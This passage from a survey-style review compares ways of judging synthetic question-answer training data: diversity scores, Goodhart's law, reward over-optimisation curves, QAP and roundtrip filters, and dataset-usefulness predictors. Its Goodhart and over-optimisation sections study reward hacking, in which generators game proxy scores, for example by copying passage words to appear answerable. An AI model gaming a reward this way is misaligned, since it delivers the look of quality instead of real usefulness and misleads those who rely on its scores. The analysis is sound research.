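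The researchers trained a BERT student on each generator's data and then on SQuAD. Its F1 on SQuAD was 83.5 without generated data, 84.7 with about 1.2 million pairs from the reward-trained generator, and 84.5 with 432,000 pairs from the varied one. They also tested the students on 12 other question sets, including paraphrases, questions with typing errors, and questions designed to mislead. The varied generator's data did not lower F1 on any of the 12, while the reward-trained generator's data lowered it slightly on two. Averaged over the 12 sets, F1 was 65.4 without generated data, 67.1 with the reward-trained generator, and 67.5 with the varied one. But the varied generator's lead comes from a set with only 56 questions, and without that set the varied generator is 0.2 points behind.

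The experiment therefore shows only that varied, error-filled data can be about as useful as cleaner data. Training on SQuAD afterwards may have corrected much of what the student model learned from bad examples. The generators also used different passages, so variety was not the only difference between them. Shinoda and colleagues warn that questions without valid answers could lower scores on tests such as SQuAD 2.0, where the student model must recognise unanswerable questions.

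Larger language models also differ in how they balance variety and correctness. *YourBench* (2025), a system that writes test questions from documents, compared 26 models. For validity, annotators judged whether about 2,000 of the questions were clear and answerable from the source. The diversity score combined how far apart the questions were on average, in a language model's numerical representation of their meaning, with how evenly they were spread over clusters of similar questions. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest validity, 0.96, and the lowest diversity, 0.26. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest diversity, 0.93, with a validity of 0.81. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.90 on both, so high validity doesn't require low diversity. Because *YourBench* uses its questions to test models, the comparison can't show which balance would be best for training.

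### Scores that take variety into account

Sultan and colleagues proposed an intrinsic score that rewards both accuracy and diversity. It goes through human-written questions word by word, giving the generator the passage, the answer and the earlier words of the question. Accuracy is the average probability that the generator, after the nucleus cut-off, gives to the next human word. Diversity is how often the nucleus contains that word at all. The score is

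w × accuracy + (1 − w) × diversity

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. They calculated it for the 32 combinations of a generator and a value of p, and compared it with the students' F1 in many random subsets of these combinations. The median rank correlation was above 0.9 for subsets of every size, both on SQuAD and on NewsQA. For ROUGE, the best of the similarity scores, it was low and sometimes negative.

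The weight on accuracy was 0.7 for SQuAD and 0.8 for NewsQA, and the researchers did not check these choices on a separate group of generators. The correlations are therefore probably optimistic, although the researchers report that the score beat the existing ones for a wide range of weights. The invented distribution for the first word shows how much the weight can matter. If human questions began with each word as often as the generator predicts, accuracy and diversity would both be 0.48 at p = 0.1, and 0.33 and 0.96 at p = 0.95. The wider nucleus would then score higher with a weight of 0.7 (0.52 against 0.48) but lower with a weight of 0.8 (0.46 against 0.48).

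The diversity term can only rise as p increases. With a weight of 0.7, the score in this example would be slightly higher still if the generator sampled from all words, including unsuitable ones. Sultan and colleagues tested nothing above 0.95, so they could not tell whether their score would fall if the questions became too varied. The score also requires access to the generator's probabilities, so it can't be used to judge a dataset of unknown origin.

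Lee and colleagues proposed reverse QA-based evaluation, which trains a QA model on human-written questions and tests it on generated ones. The standard procedure does the opposite. If the model does badly, the generated questions may contain something that the human-written ones did not teach it. The table gives exact match on SQuAD for both procedures.

| Generator | Standard evaluation | Reverse evaluation |
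|---|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 56.08 | 62.49 |
| Trained with rewards | 60.49 | 74.23 |
| With varied questions | 58.66 | 40.00 |
| With varied questions and answers | 69.46 | 37.57 |
| With answers tied more closely to questions | 71.18 | 38.80 |

A low reverse value can also mean that the questions are wrong. If a pair gives "John Locke" as the answer to "who opposed the separation of powers?", a good QA model will answer "Thomas Hobbes" and be marked wrong, just as it would if it failed a valid question that was too hard. Lee and colleagues therefore treat a low value as a good sign only when the standard evaluation is high. They also had 20 people compare question-answer pairs from their full system with pairs from the imitation-trained generator. The judges found the full system's pairs more consistent with the passage in 50% of cases and less consistent in 34%, so errors alone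 probably do not explain the low reverse values.

Even so, the reverse value is a poor guide to the size of the benefit. Varying the questions lowered it by 22 points. Varying the answers as well lowered it by only about two further points, but helped the student far more than varying the questions had. Training with rewards made the generated questions easier for a QA model trained on human data, but also more useful.

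Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, separate closeness to a reference dataset from coverage of it. Their method represents each text as a point, so that similar texts lie close together. Let A be the average distance from a generated text to its nearest reference text. Let W be the average distance when the program has to match the generated texts with the whole reference dataset as cheaply as possible, leaving no reference text out. With κ as the average distance between reference texts,

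fidelity = e^(−A/κ) and diversity = e^(−(W − A)/κ)

Suppose two reference texts are 10 units apart, and both generated texts are copies of the first. A is 0, so fidelity is a perfect 1. But one copy has to be matched with the second reference text, so W is 5. The average κ is also 5, because it includes the distance from each text to itself, so diversity is e^(−1), or about 0.37.

The researchers tested the scores on GSM8K, which has about 7,400 school mathematics problems for training and 1,300 for testing. They had GPT-4.1 write variations on between 0.1% and 10% of the training problems and GPT-5.2 write the solutions, producing seven datasets of about the same size. At the low end, about seven problems had 999 variations each. They then trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset and measured its accuracy on the test problems. Accuracy correlated at 0.973 with the diversity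 score and −0.670 with the fidelity score, though with only seven datasets the second correlation is not statistically significant.

This is the most direct evidence that variety itself helps, because Wang and colleagues changed the number of original problems while keeping the amount of data nearly constant. The datasets with more variety also contained more human-written problems, but that is unlikely to explain the result, because a dataset with one variation on every training problem and no human-written problems trained a better model than the original GSM8K did. The evidence for the diversity score is weaker, because any measure that rose steadily with the number of original problems would have correlated strongly with accuracy here, and the experiment did not include a dataset that was varied but full of errors.

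## Is this Goodhart's law, and does a score work better as a filter than as a reward?

Goodhart's law, often blamed when a score rises and usefulness doesn't, covers several different problems. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. The regressional variant makes gains smaller than expected, while the other three can turn gains into losses.

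### What a correlation of 0.439 predicts

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, a score is the true quality plus random error. Questions with very high scores tend to have both high quality and a positive error, so they tend to be worse than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

The correlation of 0.439 between Hosking and Riedel's QA reward and human ratings of relevance gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that score and quality are jointly normal, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. Then

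expected quality = 0.439 × score

If a program picks the highest-scoring of 100 questions, that question's score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its quality will be only about 1.1 standard deviations above average. If the score measured quality perfectly, the program could get the same quality by choosing from just four or five questions.

Choosing from 1,000 questions raises the score to 3.2 and the quality to 1.4. Quality grows more slowly than the score, but it never falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same result whenever quality and error are independent and normally distributed.

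The regressional variant could explain why Zhang and Bansal's rewards clearly raised the automatic scores but helped the student models only a little. It can't explain why ratings of Hosking and Riedel's questions fell after training on rewards.

### How gains turn into losses

In the extremal variant, the score tracks quality over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Hosking and Riedel's QA model had a similar limit because it was trained on questions that people wrote, and the generated question "who in anglicans ?" is unlike any of them.

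A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen even with a good correlation. Three possible outputs have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score also rewards an irrelevant feature, which the worst output has a lot of, so the three scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Suppose a generator writes these outputs 50%, 45% and 5% of the time (these percentages are invented). The correlation between score and quality is then 0.72, much higher than Hosking and Riedel's 0.439. But the more outputs the program can choose from, the more likely they are to include the worst one, which is always chosen because it has the highest score.

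| Outputs to choose from | Average quality of the choice, jointly normal case (standard deviations above average) | Average quality of the choice, three-output example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.40 |

A correlation measured on a generator's ordinary output can't distinguish these two cases, because the harmful output is too rare to affect it much.

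In the causal variant, someone changes the score without changing what it normally reflects, as when a teacher alters grades. The closest parallel in question generation is copying words from the text around the answer. When a person's question shares words with that text, it is usually because the person is asking about the fact stated there. The shared words and the ease of finding the answer both come from that choice of fact. A generator that just inserts the words makes the answer easy to find even if the question isn't sensible. The same reasoning applies to the "what year" questions in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. These cases also fit the extremal variant, because the questions are unlike the QA model's training data. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together.

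The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law involves another agent with goals of its own. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Reinforcement learning also adds a reward, on top of whatever the generator was already trained to do, but it reinforces any question that happens to score well, so treating the generator as a scheming agent explains nothing further. The researcher fits the role of the agent better. Sultan and colleagues found that beam search gave higher BLEU scores and usually worse training data than nucleus sampling, so researchers who need to beat the last paper's BLEU have a possible incentive to use beam search, though this motive is not documented.

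Some of the mismatches have a simpler explanation than Goodhart's law, because the score never measured the relevant property. BLEU does not reward variety, and the answerability reward of Xie and colleagues barely reflected answerability. In both cases there was hardly any relationship for optimisation to weaken. Optimising less can help against a Goodhart effect, but a different measure is needed when the score doesn't capture the property.

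### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimisation gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to compare pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

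They used two kinds of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured the strength of optimisation by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of outputs before and after optimisation and is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

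or about 3.6 for the best of 100. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score rises and then falls. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Because KL grows slowly with n, the gain may not disappear until n is very large. If the peak came at n = 100, the gain would not disappear completely until n reached about five million. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

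Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to extremal effects, because regressional effects alone would keep the gold score rising. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at any given distance.

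The same curve has appeared with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions with rewards based on rubrics (lists of grading criteria). The true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy climbed to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

### When is it safe to optimise a proxy?

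An inaccurate proxy isn't always dangerous. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. Optimising this score does no harm because it still ranks every output correctly. The danger depends on whether large errors occur on bad outputs.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimising a score depends on the tail of its error, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the analysis to errors that are related to quality. They call the law benign when quality and error are both normally distributed and quality varies more than error. Raising the minimum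 score then keeps improving quality, even though the correlation among the remaining outputs shrinks towards zero. In another of their examples, where very large errors are more common and tend to occur at low quality, raising the minimum score drives quality down to its lowest possible value. A meaningless question that copies the words around its answer is an example of a large error at low quality.

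Hosking and Riedel found that their scores hardly separated mediocre questions from good ones, but this can happen even in the benign case. Under the jointly normal model, a correlation of 0.439 over all questions drops to about 0.20 among the top-scoring tenth, simply because those questions have such similar scores. A weak correlation at the top therefore does not prove that further optimisation will do harm. The evidence of harm in Hosking and Riedel's experiment is the fall in human ratings.

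*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under best-of-n, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so the best n is fairly easy to search for. The paper's method, HedgeTune, does this search, but it needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. This is a serious obstacle for training data, because nobody knows how useful a single question is to a student model. Human ratings could replace the true scores, but they are another proxy.

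How far one can safely go also depends on how much data went into the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied proxies learned from M comparisons between pairs of outputs. They proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise this limit, and it risks over-optimisation. The logarithm grows very slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by only 38%.

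The researchers tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The formula doesn't apply directly to QAP, because QAP's model was trained on questions and answers, not on comparisons between generated questions. If anything, that is worse, because its training included no examples of bad questions.

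### The QAP filter

A score can also serve as a filter. The generator stays as it is, and a program discards the low-scoring questions. Hosking and Riedel suggested this use because their scores were good at identifying the worst questions.

Zhang and Bansal used QAP as a filter, reasoning that a low value probably means the question and answer don't match. They filtered about 120,000 question-answer pairs whose questions came from their best generator, then trained BiDAF students on the remaining pairs, with and without SQuAD's human-written questions. The table gives EM / F1 on the half of SQuAD's development set they used to choose settings.

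| Minimum QAP | Generated questions left | Generated only | With SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120,000 | 54.55 / 67.91 | 72.97 / 82.18 |
| 0.2 | 84,000 | 61.18 / 71.65 | 73.88 / 82.72 |
| 0.4 | 69,000 | 61.97 / 72.48 | 73.47 / 82.62 |
| 0.6 | 55,000 | 60.38 / 70.51 | 73.96 / 82.81 |
| 0.8 | 40,000 | 57.47 / 66.48 | 73.65 / 82.77 |

Discarding 43% of the generated questions raised EM by 7.42 points. With the same amount of generated data, training the generator on both rewards had raised EM by only 0.83 points. The two figures come from different halves of the development set, but that can't explain such a large gap. The generator had already been trained with the rewards before the filter was applied, so the filter's gain was in addition to theirs.

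The rise and fall in the third column looks like an over-optimisation curve. A higher threshold means stronger selection, and the student improves up to a threshold of 0.4 and then gets worse. The strictest filter could be favouring easy questions, or questions that copy the passage. But it also leaves only a third of the data, and students usually do worse with less data. Zhang and Bansal's results can't separate the two explanations, but training a student on 40,000 random questions from each row could. If the student at 0.8 were still worse than the one at 0.4, the shrinking dataset could not be the reason.

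The results with SQuAD show no such decline. All four filtered sets beat the unfiltered one, and they differ from each other by less than half a point, which could easily be chance. The human-written questions probably make up for whatever the strictest filter removes. Filtering doesn't have to shrink the dataset, because anyone who can generate more questions can replace the discarded ones.

The "generated only" students also had indirect help from human annotators. QAP comes from a QA model trained on SQuAD, so the filter favours pairs that agree with what that model learned there, including where answers should begin and end. The results show signs of this. Without a filter, F1 was 13.4 points higher than EM, so many answers were partly right but had the wrong boundaries. With a threshold of 0.8, EM was almost three points higher than without a filter and F1 was lower, which narrowed the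 gap to 9.0 points, about the same as for a student trained on SQuAD itself (9.3).

A student trained on SQuAD alone scored 72.52 EM on these test questions, over ten points more than one trained on the best filtered set. It is therefore fairer to test the filter on generated questions used alongside SQuAD, where filtering raised EM by 0.50 to 0.99 points over the unfiltered questions. This is still more than the average gain of 0.18 points from the rewards.

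### Roundtrip consistency

Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, used a stricter test that needs no threshold. They trained three models on human-written data and ran them in sequence:

1. The first model picks a possible answer from a passage. From a sentence about Boston playing in the first modern World Series, it picked "1903".
2. The second model writes a question for that answer: "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
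3. The third model reads the passage and the question, without the intended answer, and gives its own answer.
4. If the two answers match, the program keeps the question. Here the third model also answered "1903".

Of 16 million generated pairs, 5.6 million passed the filter. Students pretrained on filtered pairs did better than those pretrained on unfiltered pairs. Pretraining on three million examples, including some deliberately unanswerable ones, raised a BERT model's EM on SQuAD 2.0 from 78.7 to 80.1.

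The filter was far from accurate. Alberti and colleagues checked 90 examples by hand and found that 39% of those that passed were correct, compared with 16% of those that failed, so most of the training data was still wrong in some way. If these rates held for all 16 million pairs, the filter also threw away about two-fifths of the correct ones. This is a rough estimate because the sample was small.

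In *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020) tried to recover some of the lost questions by generating two for each answer and testing each separately. They trained their generating and filtering models on half of SQuAD's training data and produced questions for the other half. The table shows the EM of two student models, averaged over five random splits. BERT-345M is the researchers' own version of BERT, with better pretraining than the public BERT-Large.

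| Answers | Filter | Questions left | BERT-345M | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | None | 42,472 | 83.4 | 79.0 |
| Chosen by people | Roundtrip | 24,310 | 84.0 | 76.5 |
| Chosen by people | Two questions, then roundtrip | 47,772 | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Chosen by a model | None | 229,297 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| Chosen by a model | Roundtrip | 93,866 | 86.3 | 84.1 |
| Chosen by a model | Two questions, then roundtrip | 184,992 | 87.1 | 85.2 |

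The simple filter raised BERT-345M's EM by 7.2 points when a model chose the answers, but by only 0.6 points when people chose them. With the human-chosen answers, it lowered BERT-Large's EM by 2.5 points. Puri and colleagues attribute this drop to the smaller dataset left after filtering, saying that BERT-Large needs more examples than their own model does.

The contrast suggests that much of a filter's benefit comes from removing badly chosen answers. This may help explain why QAP worked much better as a filter than as a reward, since a program had also chosen the answers in Zhang and Bansal's 120,000 pairs. A filter can remove a pair with a bad answer, but training the generator can't fix the answer.

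A roundtrip filter also discards valid questions that its QA model can't answer. When Puri and colleagues replaced a filtering model of 345 million parameters with one of 1.2 billion, the number of questions that passed rose from 144,322 to 184,992, and the student's EM rose from 85.9 to 87.1. They think the larger model kept more good examples because it could answer more of the hard questions.

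For the same reason, *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends a filtering model that differs from the student and is preferably stronger. Its filter was trained on the human-written questions in SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA. Such a filter passes on to the student some of what a stronger model learned from human data, so not all of the student's improvement comes from the generator. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), GPT-4 checked its own question-answer pairs by answering each question again. This requires no separately trained filter, but if GPT-4 makes the same mistake twice, the bad pair passes.

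### Why a filter does less damage

A filter can only choose among questions the generator has already written. If it keeps a share s of them, no kind of question can become more than 1/s times as common as before. Zhang and Bansal's strictest threshold kept one third of the questions, so if 1% of the originals had been meaningless copies with a high QAP, at most 3% of the filtered questions would have been. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it keeps sampling from the updated generator. A rare fault can come to dominate the output, and the generator can begin to write questions it would almost never have written before.

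The same limit can be expressed in terms of KL divergence, which is log(1/s) for a filter that keeps a fraction s of the data. The divergence is 0.55 at a threshold of 0.4 and 1.10 at 0.8. The 0.8 threshold discards two thirds of the data, which is about as strong a selection as choosing the best of seven outputs and far weaker than choosing the best of 100.

A filter with a low threshold uses the score only to remove the worst questions, which is what the score does most reliably. A reward keeps pushing the generator towards the top of the scale, where the score is less reliable.

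Selection can still do harm if it is strong enough, as the three-output example shows. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n, so it can beat selection if training is stopped carefully. Filtering also can't add variety. If a generator always uses the same wording, or only asks about one part of each passage, discarding its worst questions may leave even less variety. Zhang and Bansal's results clearly favour the filter, but they come from one score and one kind of student, and from answers that needed filtering anyway.

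Whether selection helps also depends on the score and the task. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, tested scores as a way to choose which existing mathematics and logic problems to generate new data from, rather than as a filter on finished data. In each round they selected 1,000 problems, and a stronger model wrote new ones based on them to train a student model with seven or eight billion parameters. One method selected problems where a reward model gave the student's answers low scores, to concentrate on the student's weaknesses.

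Selecting problems with a reward model was not reliably better than selecting them at random. In the Game of 24, where the player makes 24 from four given numbers, it was worse than random selection because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. On ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, it did slightly better than the best overall method, which used no reward model and selected the problems on which the student was least certain of its own answers. Random selection needed 1.3 to 2 times as much data to match the best method on each task.

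## Can the usefulness of generated data be predicted without training on it?

Training a student model on every candidate dataset takes a lot of compute. A predictor that needs no training run would save most of it. *SynQuE* (Chen and Zhong, 2025) used one such predictor to score 32 datasets in 19 seconds, after a language model had converted the texts into numbers.

Predictors of this kind often help choose between datasets when the student and the task are fixed. They are less reliable across tasks. A score computed from the text alone can't be right for every student, because the same data can help one student and harm another.

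### Does the best problem-solver write the best data?

The simplest shortcut is to generate data with whichever model is best at solving problems. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* with a benchmark called AgoraBench, which covers mathematics, code and following instructions. For each domain, it includes three ways of producing data: writing new problems with answers, answering existing problems, and improving existing pairs. Six models each produced 10,000 examples in each of these nine settings, and the researchers trained the same student model, Llama-3.1-8B, on each set.

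They measured the benefit as performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = 100 × (student − base) / (reference − base)

Here "base" is the score of the untrained student, and "reference" is the score of Meta's own instruction-trained version of the same model. Suppose the base model scores 30, Meta's version 70 and the new student 44. The student has gained 14 of the 40 points between the base model and Meta's version, so PGR is 35%. A negative value means training on the data lowered the score, and a value above 100% means the student outscored Meta's version. PGR exaggerates small differences when the base and reference scores are close. If Meta's version scored only 34, a gain of one point would give a PGR of 25%.

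| Generator | Average problem-solving score | Average PGR | PGR, new code problems | PGR, improved code examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 29.5 | 73.6 | −8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 23.6 | 23.4 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4 | 19.2 | 41.9 | −11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75.0 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6 | 14.1 | 58.7 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 15.9 | 55.7 | 15.4 |

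The two averages have a correlation of about 0.50, but with only six models it would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, so we can't tell from the averages whether there is a link. The results in individual settings are more informative. The smallest Llama model wrote better new code problems than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the largest Llama, and GPT-4o was the best at writing new code problems but did harm when it rewrote existing ones. Kim and colleagues found no strong relationship across the 54 individual results.

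They then looked for predictors in the data itself, measuring the quality of the answers, the difficulty of the problems, the variety of both, and how predictable the answers were to the student. Because these features overlap, they combined them into five principal components, weighted sums that retain as much of the variation as possible.

When Kim and colleagues used the five components to predict PGR, the components explained 32.5% of its variance. If the fit used all 54 datasets, five meaningless predictors would have explained about 9% by chance. The paper also reports that the components explain 93.4% of the variance in PGR, but that figure is the share of the variance in the features that the components retain.

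All six generators date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The closest replication, *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026), used ten generators, several from 2025, to produce data in six languages other than English. Neither a generator's size nor its benchmark results significantly predicted its value as a teacher. Llama 3.1 70B ranked ninth, well behind a Gemma model with four billion parameters. However, this value combined PGR with measures of the data's quality and variety, so the study did not test usefulness alone.

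Features of the data predicted student performance better than they did in AgoraBench, explaining 66.4% of the variance in results held out from the fit. That figure may be too high because each pairing of generator and language appeared three times with different random seeds. Unless the researchers kept these repeats together when splitting the results, many held-out results had near-copies among those used for fitting. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work for a new generator or language.

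### The same data with different students

Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) show in *DataPrep-Bench* how much the usefulness of generated data depends on the student model trained on it. They had twelve systems, including ones built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, turn finance textbooks into question-answer pairs. They then added each dataset to the same general training data and trained two student models on each mixture.

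Llama-3.1-8B scored 15.1 on finance tests without training on the generated pairs and between 27.4 and 36.5 with it, so all twelve datasets helped. Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.8 without this training, and ten of the twelve datasets made it worse, one of them lowering its score to 41.9. The datasets ranked in a fairly similar order for the two students, with a correlation of about 0.72. A good metric for scoring the text might therefore have identified a suitable dataset for both, but it could not have shown that most of the datasets would make Qwen worse.

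Text from a more capable model can be less useful for training. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on plain text that four models had generated without a prompt. Text from Qwen2.5-0.5B itself helped most, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation. Text from Qwen3-8B, which is newer and more capable, helped less, and text from Llama-3.2-1B often did harm.

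The researchers also made Llama-3.2-1B the student, to test whether the small Qwen model had simply written better text than the Llama model. On the tests where Llama improved at all, training on Qwen's text now helped no more than training on Llama's own, and on two of them it helped less.

Alemohammad and colleagues also tried to explain the results by how predictable each corpus was to the Qwen student. They measured this with the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is higher for less predictable text. The values were close, at 9.10 for the student's own text and 9.01 for Llama's, yet training on its own text improved the student's reasoning results, while training on Llama's left them unchanged or worse. Similarity to the test questions didn't explain the gains either, since samples that resembled a mathematics test helped no more on that test than samples that didn't.

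The models were small and the data was unusual. An average of 9 means that the student typically gave the next token a probability of about 1 in 8,000, so the text was probably much less coherent than ordinary training data. The researchers suggest that a corpus helps when it strengthens abilities the student already has, but they did not measure this directly.

Even so, the reversal has a consequence for any score that uses only the text. Such a score ranks two datasets in the same order for every student, so if the true order differs between students, the score must be wrong for one of them. When two students' rankings of many datasets have a correlation of ρ, the average of a single score's correlations with the two rankings can't exceed

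√((1 + ρ) / 2)

*OpenDataArena* (2025), a project that has tested over 120 public training datasets, reports ρ for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. The last column follows from the formula.

| Field | Correlation between the students' rankings | Highest possible average for one score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.902 | 0.98 |
| Science | 0.354 | 0.82 |
| Code | 0.281 | 0.80 |
| General tasks | −0.323 | 0.58 |

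Dependence on the student thus hardly limits prediction in mathematics but seriously limits it for general tasks. The limits for the other three fields may be too pessimistic because the comparison includes only the best datasets in each field. Their results are close together, so chance can easily change their order.

A predictor can avoid this limit by using the student. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, took a small sample of each generator's answers and calculated how training on each answer would change the student's parameters. Their score, GRACE, combines the size of these changes with the variety of their directions. For a one-billion-parameter Llama student learning school mathematics, GRACE had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the trained student's accuracy, compared with 0.44 for the predictability of the answers and 0.11 for the generator's own accuracy.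 Choosing a generator by GRACE produced a student within 0.3 points of the best one, while choosing the most accurate generator produced a student 7.7 points below it.

In this experiment, the Llama student reached only 4% accuracy when trained on its own answers, and it learned more from a Qwen model than from any larger Llama. This shows that a student's own output isn't always its best training data, since an untrained model that can't yet solve the problems produces few good solutions. The result doesn't contradict Alemohammad and colleagues' view that usefulness depends on the pairing.

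### Comparing generated questions with real ones

Chen and Zhong assumed that a researcher has several generated datasets and a small sample of real inputs without answers, such as questions that users have typed. One of their predictors, the proxy-A-distance (PAD), measures how easily a program can tell the two apart:

1. A language model converts every real and generated question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
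2. A classifier learns from these numbers to label each question as real or generated.
3. The program calculates the share E of questions that the classifier labels wrongly.
4. PAD is 1 − 2E, and the dataset with the lowest PAD ranks first.

Suppose there are equal numbers of real and generated questions. If the classifier mislabels 40% of the questions for one dataset and 10% for another, the PADs are 0.2 and 0.8, and the first dataset is the better choice. A PAD of 0 means that the classifier does no better than guessing. PAD doesn't use the answers, so it would miss a realistic question paired with the wrong answer.

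Chen and Zhong tested PAD and four other predictors on four tasks. MMD compares the average similarity between real and generated inputs with the average similarity within each group. MDM measures only how spread out the generated inputs are. MAUVE measures unrealistic text and gaps in coverage. For LENS, one language model describes how the real and generated samples differ, and another uses the description to judge each example. The table shows the average performance of students trained on the three datasets each predictor ranked highest. The second column is the average for all datasets, which is the expected result of choosing at random.

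| Task | All datasets | PAD | MMD | MDM | MAUVE | LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 49.6 | 55.3 | 54.7 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Turning questions into database queries | 37.8 | 42.0 | 42.9 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 42.0 |
| Classifying images | 56.9 | 56.5 | 58.6 | 54.7 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Navigating websites | 25.8 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 25.8 | 26.3 | 26.3 |

All five predictors helped on the two text tasks, with gains of 2.4 to 6.0 points. On images, only MMD and LENS did better than random choice, and MDM did worse. On web navigation, no predictor gained even one point. So a researcher who doesn't know in advance which predictor suits the task will sometimes gain nothing.

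The size of the real sample also matters. On the database task, PAD's average rank correlation with student performance was 0.16 with 25 real questions and 0.59 with 50.

These results are compatible with the evidence that usefulness depends on the student. Chen and Zhong trained one kind of student for each task, so their predictors did not have to account for differences between students. They also had real examples of what the student would face, whereas a score based only on the generated text uses none.

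Liang and colleagues provide further support for comparing data with a target. They tested 18 measures on public datasets in six fields, using three student models. MMD, measured against a well-regarded dataset from the same field, was the most reliable. Its correlation with student performance was above 0.70 in mathematics, science and medicine, but no measure worked well in finance or law.

The test was easier than choosing between generators because most of the candidate datasets came from outside the field. The medical group contained one medical dataset and seven general ones, so a measure could score well largely by separating medical text from general text.

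Simpler features can even correlate positively with usefulness in one field and negatively in another. In *OpenDataArena*, the average length of a dataset's answers had a correlation of 0.81 with student performance in mathematics and −0.29 in code. A language model's ratings of problem clarity had a correlation of −0.51 with student performance in mathematics, so a filter for clear mathematics problems could favour the less useful datasets.

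### Datasets, single questions and rewards

Ranking whole datasets is easier than deciding which questions to keep, just as BLEU was better at ranking generators than at identifying questions teachers would accept. A dataset score can also reflect variety. For example, PAD's classifier would soon learn to recognise a large group of near-copies.

Choosing examples that each score well doesn't guarantee a useful training set. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (2026) compared several rules for selecting from one model's generated examples in African languages with little training data. The rules that kept the examples with the highest audited quality did not produce the best classifiers. The paper recommends reporting audited quality and classifier performance for the same selected examples, and combining quality checks with a measure of coverage or a test on real data.

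Van Duijn and colleagues advise using intrinsic scores as an additional check, not as a replacement for training a student. A predictor can reduce a long list of datasets to a few, and the researcher can then train a student on each. A mistake in the ranking does limited damage, because the researcher will still learn from the trained students which of the remaining datasets is best and whether any of them helps at all.

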